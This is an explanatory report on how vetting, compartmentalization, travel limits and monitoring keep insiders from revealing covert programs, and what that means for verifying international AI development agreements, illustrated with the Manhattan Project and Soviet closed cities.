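# Personnel controls that suppress defection from strategic AI programs

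## What insiders can reveal and how employers prevent it

Personnel controls are measures that a government or company applies to the people in a sensitive program. The employer may vet them before they join, monitor them while they work, limit where they travel and whom they meet, and punish them if they disclose what they know. These controls protect secrets, and they also make insiders less likely to tell outsiders what the program is building, whether or not the employer wants that effect.

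Controls that suppress defection matter most to a verifier, a state or international body that checks whether another party keeps an agreement. Researchers have proposed international agreements to restrict the most advanced AI development. A party could cheat on such an agreement by running a covert project, AI development that it hides from a verifier or from rival states. The verifier might learn of the project from an informant, an insider who gives outsiders information about a program by defecting, spying, blowing the whistle or talking to the press.

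### Why a verifier cares about people

Hardware is the obvious thing to check, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and the buildings and power to run them, but hardware counts miss some chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, puts chip production at 20.2 million, of which outsiders can trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Further tracing would probably still leave about a million unaccounted for. The survey concludes that nobody can fully rule out a hidden facility with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 data centre chips, though one that large would be difficult to conceal.

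Research is harder to detect than training. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an estimate that around half of the innovations used in the large models Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from China, took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Testing whether an idea still works at scale takes far more chips, which makes that stage easier to detect.

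*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes personnel-based verification, which relies on how hard it is for a large group to collude without anyone disclosing or leaking the secret. A verifier could set up a whistleblower program, interview staff who might reveal something unintentionally, or draw on national intelligence services. Little of this needs new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programs and interviews as feasible within a year. Staff can also expose attempts to defeat the hardware checks, since somebody has to tamper with the chips. Concealment can add witnesses, because it may require outside help. A state that put a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that have built one, and that company's employees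 could also disclose the project.

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers that accompanied three models released in 2023 and 2024. They found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The developers identified 85, 222 and 712 of them, respectively, as core contributors.

Each company decided for itself whom to credit on these lists. OpenAI's list leaves out Microsoft, whose cloud staff supported the training of GPT-4. The lists probably also omit the people who built and maintained the data centres, the employees of suppliers, and the developers' own product staff. Several of those groups would be important potential informants if the secret were an undeclared data centre, which has construction crews, guards and chip suppliers, along with finance and procurement staff who see the bills. If a company instead lied about what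 a known model had learned or how it performed, fewer people would know: the researchers involved, the officials who gave the order, and anyone who faked evidence for the verifier. Also, not everyone on a contributor list knew the whole project. The counts therefore indicate only a rough scale, hundreds of people or more, and don't set a minimum or maximum for the number who could inform.

An evader would try to involve fewer people. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) estimates that maintaining the equipment for one training run spread over 130 small sites might take, at a minimum, one or two people working full time. This estimate excludes the people who acquire the chips and design the model.

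Automation could also shrink the design team. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement enters into force. Baker and colleagues think leaders, data centre workers and people who oversee the systems could remain even then. The contributor counts come from models that companies built two or three years ago, and a covert project designed to avoid informants would look different.

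Few people currently have the skills for frontier AI development. Scher puts the number of relevant researchers at thousands or tens of thousands. A verifier could list them and ask to interview them, but a security service could also use such a list to watch them.

### From noticing to being believed

Suppose an engineer helps run a computing cluster in a country that has signed an agreement capping large training runs, and her employer is secretly breaking that agreement with the government's approval. For anyone abroad to act on what she has seen, she must know enough, be willing to speak, reach a listener safely, and bring proof.

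**Knowing enough.** An employee might notice that machines reserved for customer traffic have been running a single job for seven weeks. There could be an innocent explanation. Her observation becomes evidence once she compares it with what her employer told the verifier, but she may never have seen that declaration. Employers can make such comparisons harder by compartmentalizing the work, so that each person sees only part of it. This limits what staff know even when nobody is watching them.

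*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, places some hope in insiders who may be willing to reveal a secret violation because they worry about what they are building. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, writes from the recruiter's perspective. Mulligan thinks the traditional motives of a source (money, ideology, blackmail and ego) still hold, but finds that many potential sources in AI are also conflicted about their own work, and that some care much less about which country wins than about whether AI destroys everyone.

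Before granting access, employers vet people to judge whether they can be trusted. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), which applies the lessons of personnel security to AI systems, classes vetting as a "pre-trust" measure. Vetters check identity, criminal records and work history, and they may look for large debts, suspicious travel or ties to hostile groups. Governments formalise the result as a security clearance, an official decision that a person may see classified information.

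Screening before hiring can miss people who turn against their employer later. Most known insiders who betrayed an employer's trust turned after they had joined, according to Martin and Mercer, who add that the most capable may never be discovered. An engineer with no debts and an ordinary past will pass screening, but three years later she may see something that appals her. Continuous vetting addresses this by replacing a fresh investigation every few years with repeated, automated checks on cleared staff. These checks seem better suited to detecting sudden wealth or a new foreign friend than a change of conscience.

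Other controls make insiders less willing to speak by worsening the consequences. Penalties for disclosure do this directly. Keeping relatives in the country does it without an explicit threat, because an engineer whose husband and son cannot leave can work out for herself how they might suffer if she spoke. Scher suggests that offers of asylum to whistleblowers should extend to their families, which makes sense only if family ties hold people back.

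**Reaching a listener safely.** If the engineer decides to speak, encrypted messaging may not keep her safe. Baker and colleagues point out that the standard tools, including the anonymity network Tor, do not protect someone who is on camera or using a computer that the state has already compromised. Meeting in person is also dangerous. Mulligan describes cameras outside the homes and workplaces of suspected intelligence officers, and AI tools that can search the footage for unusual encounters. He says prison is the mildest outcome for a source who is caught. He also sees limits to surveillance, since no system can tell which of a city's thousands of discarded paper cups holds a memory card. But the engineer has no training in covert methods like hiding a memory card, and would probably have to learn them from the people she is trying to reach.

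A trip abroad would solve much of this, because an evening at a foreign conference may be the one occasion when her employer cannot see whom she meets. Travel limits close that opening, and they come in several forms:

- Passport custody means that an employer or agency holds employees' passports so that they cannot travel abroad without its consent.
- Travel approval is a rule that a person must have official permission before each trip abroad. It lets most trips go ahead, but it tells the employer where the person is going and gives it a chance to refuse.
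- An exit ban is a state order that stops a named person from leaving the country.

Monitoring also makes contact with outsiders risky, even for staff who never travel. Employers can use software to record messages and require staff to report their relationships.

**Carrying proof.** The listener has reason to doubt the engineer. Intelligence services have always dealt with fabricators, who invent secrets for pay, and Mulligan warns that AI has made their work easier. Someone with a plausible job title can now generate a matching backstory, documents and photographs. A genuine informant therefore needs material that others can check, but the better her evidence, the more likely it is to expose her. Monitoring is most effective at this stage. An employer can block removable drives, search bags at the door and log every file that a person opens. It can also mark each copy of a document, or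 plant slightly altered versions, so that a leaked copy identifies the reader it came from.

An exit search cannot remove what a departing insider remembers. Her memory alone will not convince a sceptical foreign government, but she can tell a verifier which building to inspect and which weeks of records to ask for. That may be enough if the agreement allows inspections.

### Which informants a control stops

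The engineer could become any of four kinds of informant. A defector leaves the program's country for another or switches allegiance. A recruited spy stays in the job and reports to a foreign service, often for years. A whistleblower takes evidence of wrongdoing to a body responsible for acting on it, such as a regulator or a verifier. A press source takes it to a reporter. Each needs different things, so a control that stops one can have little effect on another.

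| Informant | What the person needs | Controls that bear hardest | Controls that matter less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | A way out, and a life afterwards | Travel limits; relatives kept at home | Searches and file logs, if the person carries only memories |
| Recruited spy | Repeated secret contact | Monitoring of movements and messages | Travel limits, where the handler works locally |
| Whistleblower | An authority that will listen and give protection | Penalties for disclosure | Travel limits, if the authority has an office nearby |
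| Press source | One private conversation | Monitoring of messages; penalties for disclosure | Travel limits, where independent reporters work in the same city |

Holding employees' passports may keep them from defecting but do nothing to stop a researcher from telephoning a journalist. Conversely, a company that traces every leak to the press may be unable to stop an employee from resigning and moving abroad.

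Whether a disclosure counts as whistleblowing or defection depends partly on who is judging. The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers having states pay legitimate whistleblowers, but acknowledges that this may look like paying citizens to defect. A government that regards the verifier as a foreign power will treat reporting to it as espionage, even if the treaty calls it whistleblowing.

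### The same controls against theft

An employer with nothing illicit to hide may also use these controls, because AI companies do lose secrets to their own staff. In January 2026 a jury found Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, guilty of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI computing systems to benefit two Chinese companies. In August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), a judge threw out the seven counts of economic espionage for lack of evidence that Ding meant or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the verdict on theft of trade secrets. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports. Prosecutors said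 he began stealing three years after he joined, while a young Chinese company was courting him, so a check at hiring would have come too early. Close monitoring of files might have caught him, but it would also catch the imagined engineer as she gathered her proof.

Security specialists describe much the same measures when their only concern is theft. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sets out five levels of protection for the techniques behind AI progress, each matched to a stronger attacker than the last. These techniques are hard to guard because a person can pass one on in a short conversation, and experts at the workshop behind the report consistently ranked human spying as the top threat.

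The third level adds screening of new hires and software that flags unusual behaviour. The fourth, meant to withstand most operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies, adds approval for foreign travel, mandatory reporting of relationships, and surveillance that combines door logs, trips and the content of messages. At the fifth, staff hold government clearances or pass an equivalent check, face tighter limits on travel, and may have to live on site, partly, the report says, to reduce unsupervised contact with outsiders. The report does not urge any company to go that far, and it includes protection for whistleblowers from the second level up. Still, a company that adopted the top levels for honest reasons would obstruct nearly every step the engineer has to take.

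This overlap leaves an outsider with two questions. The first is how much the controls reduce what outsiders can expect to learn from informants if a program exists, including what they may infer from hearing nothing. Years of silence are some evidence that there is no secret program if staff are free to talk, but weaker evidence if staff live on site and their employer holds their passports. Estimating how much weaker requires a probability calculation.

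The controls themselves may also reveal a sensitive program, since a verifier may notice that a company has collected its researchers' passports even if no researcher ever speaks. The strength of this evidence depends on how common the control is where no covert project exists (the base rate) and how much more likely the verifier is to observe it if a covert project exists than if one does not (the likelihood ratio). If fear of theft alone would lead almost every serious AI company to adopt a control, the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the verifier learns almost nothing from seeing it.

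## The Manhattan Project, 1942 to 1945

The Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. The Army took charge of it in 1942, and General Leslie Groves, an engineer, ran it for the rest of the war. Its three main sites were Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where plants enriched uranium; Hanford, Washington, where reactors made plutonium; and Los Alamos, New Mexico, where physicists under J. Robert Oppenheimer designed the weapons. Much of the record is now public, including wartime Soviet messages that American codebreakers later read, so historians can compare what the project's security officers believed about Soviet informants with what those informants passed on.

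### A large workforce and a small circle

At its peak in June 1944 the project employed about 129,000 people, including some 84,500 construction workers. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), by the historian Alex Wellerstein, gives a slightly lower peak of 125,310, from a once-secret Army report that counted only contractors' employees. Turnover was high, with construction crews at Hanford losing an average of 20 percent of their workers a month through illness, bad conditions, better jobs and dismissals. Wellerstein estimates that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. Most of them had left by then and could describe whatever they had seen.

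Very few of the project's workers had seen anything that explained its purpose. Just after the bombings, *Life* magazine estimated that a few dozen people had known the full meaning of the project and that perhaps a thousand others had known it involved atoms. The first number looks low, because senior scientists and engineers generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Security and Secrecy* (2014). They wore white badges, which at Los Alamos admitted them to Oppenheimer's talks on the project's progress. Los Alamos had a couple of thousand workers at most, many in support jobs. An estimate of around a thousand people with real knowledge fits both accounts, though it could be wrong by a factor of two or three.

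Groves used compartmentalization, which he called the heart of security, to limit how many people understood the project. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, describes how extensively the Army applied it. Managers organised staff into small teams that could not discuss one another's work. The Army split up plant blueprints before distributing them and required suppliers to make and assemble equipment in different places. Plant managers divided orders for raw materials among several firms. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, officials gave workers a plausible but false explanation of the process and the product. An operator there who wanted to expose the project could have revealed the plant's location and size, but would have given a false account of what it made and how.

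Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who worked on the project, told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the uranium bomb by eighteen months because nobody could combine what different people knew. Edward Condon, a prominent physicist, left Los Alamos after a month, saying the security policy depressed him. Groves, however, thought compartmentalization made people more efficient because it kept them to their own work.

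### Vetting and surveillance

The FBI checked workers for criminal records and ties to Axis sympathisers, and sometimes questioned their relatives and former employers. Investigators could compare fingerprints with the bureau's collection, which held about 10 million records by 1944, according to Wellerstein. Tagg (2016), in *CIC Detachment ensures success of Manhattan Project*, an Army history, credits John Lansdale, the project's security chief, with 400,000 background investigations of potential staff. That is fewer than Wellerstein's figure of 485,000 workers, and some of the investigations concerned applicants whom the project turned away. Unless Wellerstein's figure counts many people twice, some workers had no full investigation, although the Nuclear Museum says that every worker underwent a rigorous check.

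Investigators did further checks on people whose first check raised doubts or turned up too little information, typically scientists who had recently arrived from abroad. The project was short of trained people, so a bad result did not always exclude someone. Groves weighed the risk each person posed against what that person could contribute. He later wrote that speed had been "paramount".

Oppenheimer benefited from this policy. He had given money to causes that the Communist Party supported, and his wife, brother and sister-in-law were former members. In June 1943 Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer investigating Soviet spying at Berkeley, reported that Oppenheimer might still have a connection to the party. Pash proposed assigning him two bodyguards who would also watch him, with protection from Axis agents as the stated reason. The next month Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance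 regardless of the information against him, calling him "absolutely essential to the project".

Counterintelligence agents accompanied Oppenheimer and his fellow physicists Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Enrico Fermi almost continuously. The Army had suggested that the guards also serve as their drivers to conceal their purpose. In August 1943 Oppenheimer told Pash that someone had been acting as an intermediary between Berkeley staff and the Soviets, but he refused to name the man until Groves ordered him to. He then named Haakon Chevalier, a friend who taught French literature at Berkeley. The episode came up at the 1954 hearing that ended Oppenheimer's clearance.

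Controls on ordinary staff were tightest at Los Alamos. Censors read all incoming and outgoing mail and removed anything about the site's location or work. When Richard Feynman, a young theorist, exchanged coded puzzles with his wife, security officers questioned him and asked him to stop. Fences and guards surrounded the site. Nobody could travel between project sites without Groves's permission, and for much of the war residents needed approval for personal trips beyond the surrounding part of New Mexico. But staff still got leave, and soldiers got furloughs.

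Elsewhere, Army agents worked undercover in offices, laboratories and plants. Surveillance squads followed suspects, using telephoto lenses and hidden microphones. *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (Aftergood, 2014) quotes a page of the Army's internal history about one agent who worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years and another who started as a bellhop and became bell captain within months. The counterintelligence detachment grew from 162 people to 309, roughly one for every few hundred workers.

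The Army counted its cases. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014), published by the Federation of American Scientists, draws these totals from the same internal history:

- More than 1,500 cases in which someone passed classified information to an unauthorised person
- More than 1,000 general investigations of subversion
- About 200 cases of suspected sabotage
- About 100 cases of suspected espionage

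Most of the 1,500 cases were "loose talk", meaning careless remarks, not attempts to expose anything. Investigators traced them anyway, partly because a careless leak might point to espionage. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Employees who leaked information usually received a reprimand, a reminder of the Espionage Act and a warning not to do it again. The Army took corrective action in more than 1,200 violations. The internal history attributes secrecy mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front, motives that a peacetime employer can't count on.

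### The informants who got through

Most of the known informants worked for the Soviet Union, an American ally. The Army detected some of them. By February 1943 counterintelligence agents knew that Communists and sympathisers at Berkeley's Radiation Laboratory were passing information to party members, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory discharged the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into posts where it could watch them. In Chicago, a Soviet agent obtained considerable technical information from employees of the Metallurgical Laboratory before the FBI found out in April 1944. The Army had by then sent one of those employees, a reserve officer, to northern Canada, and he had taken highly classified papers with him. Security officers had the papers confiscated from his baggage and moved him to the Pacific.

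Aftergood points out that the Army was wrong to conclude, in its 1944 history, that prompt action had prevented spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. Counterintelligence officers did not learn of the spying at Los Alamos until the late summer of 1945, after the war. Four of the people they missed show how different kinds of vetting failed.

**Klaus Fuchs** was a German physicist who fled to Britain in 1933 and came to America with a British team in 1943. He had been an active Communist in Germany. British security had a report saying so, but it came from the Nazi authorities, and officials discounted it. The Americans then relied on Britain's assurance instead of investigating him themselves. Fuchs had been spying since 1941, although the National Counterintelligence Center dates his first disclosures to June 1945. In America he handed documents to Harry Gold, a chemist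 who acted as a courier, first in New York and later in Massachusetts and Santa Fe. The documents included a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

**Theodore Hall** graduated from Harvard at 18 and soon afterwards went to Los Alamos, where he was among the youngest physicists. The vetting did not exclude him, although he had been active in left-wing and labour politics as a student. A person that young has little history to investigate. While on leave in New York in October 1944, he sought out a Soviet contact on his own initiative and offered what he knew. His former roommate, Saville Sax, helped him make contact and later carried messages.

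**David Greenglass**, an Army machinist, had belonged to the Young Communist League, but the Army sent him to Los Alamos anyway. His brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, recruited him through Greenglass's wife, Ruth, who brought the request on a visit to New Mexico. Greenglass supplied sketches and notes while on furlough in New York in January 1945. Gold collected more from him in Albuquerque that June, on the same trip as his meeting with Fuchs.

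**George Koval** was a trained Soviet military intelligence officer who was born in Iowa. His family moved to the Soviet Union in 1932, and he returned in 1940 under his own name. Vetting missed his eight years there. The Army drafted him, noticed his scientific ability and assigned him to radiation safety, a job that took him through many buildings. Smith, the historian of the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge, confirms that he worked there. Koval later moved to a laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, that made the polonium for the bombs' triggers. He reported to a Soviet handler in the United States, but how he delivered his material is much less clear than in the other three cases.

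Three of the four had political pasts that might have led a stricter security service to reject them, though the same test would have excluded Oppenheimer. Mail censorship did little to stop people who handed over papers in person or waited until they were on leave. None of the four had to go abroad to reach a foreign government, because Soviet officers and their couriers were already working in American cities.

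The Soviet service also had a network of party members and sympathisers who could identify likely sources, vouch for them and carry their papers. A new verification body would lack such a network.

### Rotblat and the other objectors

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944. He had agreed to work on the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. When he learned late that year that the Germans had given up their bomb project, he asked to leave.

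Rotblat described what followed in a 1985 essay. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file that portrayed him as a spy who meant to return to Britain, fly to Soviet-held Poland and hand over the secrets. Part of it had a basis in fact, because he had been meeting an acquaintance in Santa Fe, which broke a security rule even though his superior had approved the visits. The rest included reports of conversations on dates that he could easily show to be false. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and his superior agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was in Poland. He sailed on Christmas Eve. A box of his notes and letters had vanished from the train on his way to the ship.

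This is Rotblat's own recollection, forty years after the event. If it is accurate, the surveillance mistook an objector for a spy while real spies were working in the same laboratory. It also gave officials leverage over Rotblat, who had reason to fear an accusation because he had broken a minor rule and announced his disagreement. Fuchs and Hall had been careful not to draw attention to their views.

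Hall's and Rotblat's motives were partly similar. Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb, which is also a kind of conscientious objection. But Hall had a friend who could help him reach a foreign power and was willing to use that help, while Rotblat raised his objection with his superiors and then kept his promise.

He seems to have had no one else to tell. In June 1943 the government's Office of Censorship had asked editors and broadcasters to publish nothing about atomic energy, and they mostly complied. By the middle of 1944 seven leaders in Congress had received a briefing and promised to keep the matter quiet. A member of the House who asked about rumours of waste in 1945 was promised a guided visit in return for not objecting to the funds in public. Other scientists with doubts stayed inside official channels. In July 1945 Szilard collected dozens of signatures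 on a petition to President Truman about using the bomb and sent it through the Army, which apparently did not deliver it to Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

The war contributed to this restraint alongside the security rules, because an objector who went public would have been warning Germany or Japan. The Soviet government received thousands of pages of technical material, but neither the public nor most of Congress heard from a single insider who objected. A verifier that depended on people like Rotblat coming forward would probably have learned nothing, despite these leaks to Soviet intelligence.

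### The missing papers

Soviet scientists got another clue from a control that physicists had imposed on themselves. *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history by Weart, traces this control to Szilard, who had worried about nuclear explosives since 1933. In 1935 Szilard suggested that physicists share dangerous results privately among colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. His colleagues were unenthusiastic.

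Secrecy became an urgent question in January 1939, when physicists in America learned that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could split a uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction would follow. Szilard asked Fermi, then at Columbia University, to keep work on this quiet. Fermi replied "Nuts!" By mid-March both men had found that splitting uranium does release neutrons. Fermi disliked secrecy but agreed to follow a majority of his colleagues, and he asked the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal, to delay their papers.

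Szilard's friends won promises of support from a laboratory in Washington and from leading physicists in Britain, but they could not persuade Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris. Joliot believed in open science, and his team doubted that every laboratory would honour an unprecedented pact proposed by two refugees. They also feared losing credit, and with it funding. A news item had wrongly persuaded them that the essential result was already public in America. They decided to publish, and the Columbia group gave up on the pact. In April 1939 the French group estimated that each fission released between three and four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany soon wrote to their governments about uranium.

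The second attempt succeeded, in part because France was falling to the German army. In February 1940 Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his paper on how a reactor might work. That spring Columbia's administrators persuaded Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a paper from Berkeley describing the first step towards making plutonium, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was writing to journal editors on behalf of a National Research Council committee, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. The committee would circulate the sensitive ones to a few researchers and eventually publish them with their original dates, so that authors would not lose credit.

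Within weeks American journals had stopped publishing significant work on fission, although no law required them to. The National Counterintelligence Center dates the committee to April 1940, but Weart's account, based on the scientists' letters, makes early June more likely.

The halt did slow the German program. German scientists made their own measurement of carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that Fermi's unpublished figure could have changed the direction of their work.

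The "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications was also visible to the public, because TIME reported it and noted that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it now appeared once a month instead of twice.

In early 1942, Georgy Flerov, a 28-year-old Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and found nothing new on fission. Two years earlier he had helped discover that uranium atoms sometimes split without being struck by a neutron. He could reasonably have expected American physicists to respond to that result, but he found no response. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb. In April 1942, after failing to interest his colleagues and government officials in resuming nuclear research, he wrote to Stalin and urged him to start a Soviet program.

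Flerov was right, but the missing papers had other possible explanations. The Soviet Union had suspended its own nuclear research in 1941 because most of its physicists had moved to other war work, and American physicists might have done the same. His inference was strong because he knew the subject well enough to tell which papers should have existed.

Historians give Flerov's letter less weight than popular accounts, which often say that it started the Soviet bomb project. A New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb says it is unclear whether the letter would have made a difference by itself. Soviet intelligence in London had obtained an official British assessment of the bomb in autumn 1941, months before Flerov wrote. The Soviet government ordered uranium research to resume in September 1942, five months after the letter, when it had both the spies'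 reports and Flerov's argument. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says that the authorities recalled Flerov from the front in 1943 as intelligence confirmed the Western work. The spies supplied the details, and the letter probably helped to make their reports credible.

### Four figures

Four figures allow a comparison with other secret programs:

| Measure | Manhattan Project |
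|---|---|
| People with real knowledge | About 1,000, out of some 485,000 who worked on it |
| Duration in secret | About three years, from the summer of 1942 to August 1945 |
| Known informants | At least six: Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Koval; Oscar Seborer, a Los Alamos technician whom historians identified in 2019; and Russell McNutt, an engineer who supplied plant designs. The Berkeley and Chicago suspects would raise the total |
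| First outside knowledge | Autumn 1941 for British work on the bomb; April 1942 for Flerov's inference about America; by February 1943 for stolen information from inside the American project |

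## Soviet closed cities and the secret biological weapons program

Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass passed on secrets from Los Alamos while on leave or in a nearby town, to people who already lived in America. The Soviet Union gave the staff of its own bomb program few such chances. For about ten years it kept them in fenced cities they could seldom leave, and for much longer it kept almost everyone inside the country. A later Soviet program, which developed biological weapons in breach of a treaty, relied less on fences and more on a civilian cover story and the closed border.

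### Fences, passes and holidays

Between 1946 and 1957 the Soviet government founded ten closed cities for nuclear work, most of them in the Urals and western Siberia, according to Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*. Scientists at Arzamas-16 (now Sarov) designed nuclear weapons, and workers at Chelyabinsk-40 (now Ozersk) made plutonium. Mapmakers left the cities out, and in unclassified papers officials called each one by another town's name and a number.

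Arzamas-16 covered 232 square kilometres inside a double fence. The fence enclosed the town, a good deal of forest, and separate technical areas with their own fences and armed guards. Residents of the zone outside the fence needed permits, and strangers could not stay there overnight or pick mushrooms.

Job candidates needed a recommendation from someone already in the program, and the security service, later called the KGB, investigated their backgrounds. New residents then signed an agreement not to disclose anything about the city, including the names of nearby rivers and the route they had taken to get there. They could not make personal telephone calls outside the city, and censors read all their letters.

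At first residents could leave only on business, with rare exceptions for medical treatment or a family emergency. The city's security director had to approve each trip, and his officers checked how long it lasted. By 1954 managers could let selected workers go away for holidays or study, but travellers had to have their routes approved and sign another nondisclosure agreement. Workers who stayed in the city for the holiday received a bonus of half a month's salary. In 1957 every resident finally got a pass to leave for a day at will.

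Residents had reasons to put up with this, since they had better housing, food, goods and health care than other Soviet citizens, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Their children also learned secrecy. Nadezhda Kutepova, who was born in Ozersk, recalls in Gateway to Russia's *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia* that when she visited her grandmother in the 1970s and 1980s, her parents told her never to tell anyone where she came from, and to break off the conversation and get away if someone asked.

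The people who built the cities were harder to control, because many were prisoners. More than 20,000 worked at Ozersk in late 1947. Bukharin describes a policy of choosing men with years left to serve, so that none would soon be free to talk. When construction ended, the authorities sent them to finish their sentences at Vorkuta, a remote group of camps, and then released them to the far north or Central Asia. Some could not return to central Russia until 1955. Soldiers who worked on construction signed 25-year nondisclosure agreements, and the security service had orders to then keep them on as civilian workers on other secret projects.

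Inside the plants, managers divided knowledge as strictly as Groves had. Mikhail Gladyshev, who ran the plutonium purification shop at Ozersk, packed plutonium paste into boxes for the next plant without knowing how much was in them. Even after he became chief engineer, only the plant's director knew the production plan.

A resident who got out of the city still needed an exit visa to go abroad, as everyone in the Soviet Union did. Officials could refuse one on the ground that the applicant had known state secrets. Many Jews who applied to emigrate to Israel in the 1970s and 1980s were refused on this ground and became known as refuseniks. For some, the restriction lasted years after they had left the job used to justify it. Officials also cited secrecy when refusing people whose work seemed to have little to do with weapons, so outsiders could learn little from a refusal about what the applicant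 knew.

### The estimate of September 1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan on 29 August 1949. Five days later, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive dust on its filters. The Air Force's detection network had already raised 111 alerts, all with natural causes, so scientists spent almost three weeks checking the samples. On 20 September, when that work was nearly complete, the CIA's estimates office issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. President Truman announced the test three days later. Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified records, attributes that estimate partly to the distance between the office and the government's scientific intelligence staff.

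The forecast had become less accurate as analysts worked on it. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), the office predicted in October 1946 that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. By July 1948 it considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date and mid-1953 the most likely. *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the paper that went to Truman that month, also relayed a report that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by a lack of progress in the summer of 1947, which may have been true but made the program seem further from a bomb than it was.

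Soviet secrecy explains part of the error. American analysts had hoped to follow the program through published papers, as Georgy Flerov had once followed American physics, but Soviet scientists had stopped discussing nuclear research openly when the war began. By March 1948, CIA officers in the field were reporting that no useful scientific information was coming out of the country. The analysts relied instead on prewar geological surveys, which suggested that the Soviet Union had too little good uranium ore for a large program.

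But the analysts had better evidence from an informant. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his plant was making very pure calcium, a metal that can be used to extract uranium from its ore. By January the plant was shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. A source at the plant later supplied shipping papers for three railway wagons bound for Elektrostal, a town near Moscow where German specialists were making uranium metal. That much calcium could have been used to produce about 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts saw that this figure did not fit their estimate of Soviet ore reserves, but they kept the estimate. The reserves were larger than they thought, because Soviet miners were already working deposits in the Urals.

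The missed date is therefore weaker evidence for the effectiveness of personnel controls than it first appears. The controls kept the Americans from hearing from anyone inside the bomb laboratory, but they did not stop a supplier in occupied Germany from reporting. His report did not change the forecast because the people who received it trusted the geological evidence more.

After the test, CIA officials preferred to compare its date with the earliest one they had considered possible. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), issued in late October, cited only the mid-1950 date from the summer's estimate. The agency's director told Congress that the estimate was off by a few months, but it was off by nearly four years when measured against the date the CIA had considered most likely.

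### The Germans and their letters

In 1945 and 1946, Soviet officers recruited German and Austrian nuclear specialists. Some came willingly and others were forced, but the Soviet program could not hold them forever. *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, CIA analyst Lowenhaupt's account of the search for them, says that by the end of 1945 Western intelligence knew of well over a hundred technicians grouped around a few leading scientists. They included Gustav Hertz, a Nobel laureate, and Nikolaus Riehl, an expert on uranium metal.

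Security around the specialists was loose at first. By early 1947, four German scientists had travelled to the Soviet Union for job interviews, returned to East Germany and then gone over to the West. One of them, Adolf Krebs, could say which group worked where and on what. Soviet officials then stopped telling East Germans anything about the specialists and gave them all the same return address, a post-office box in Moscow.

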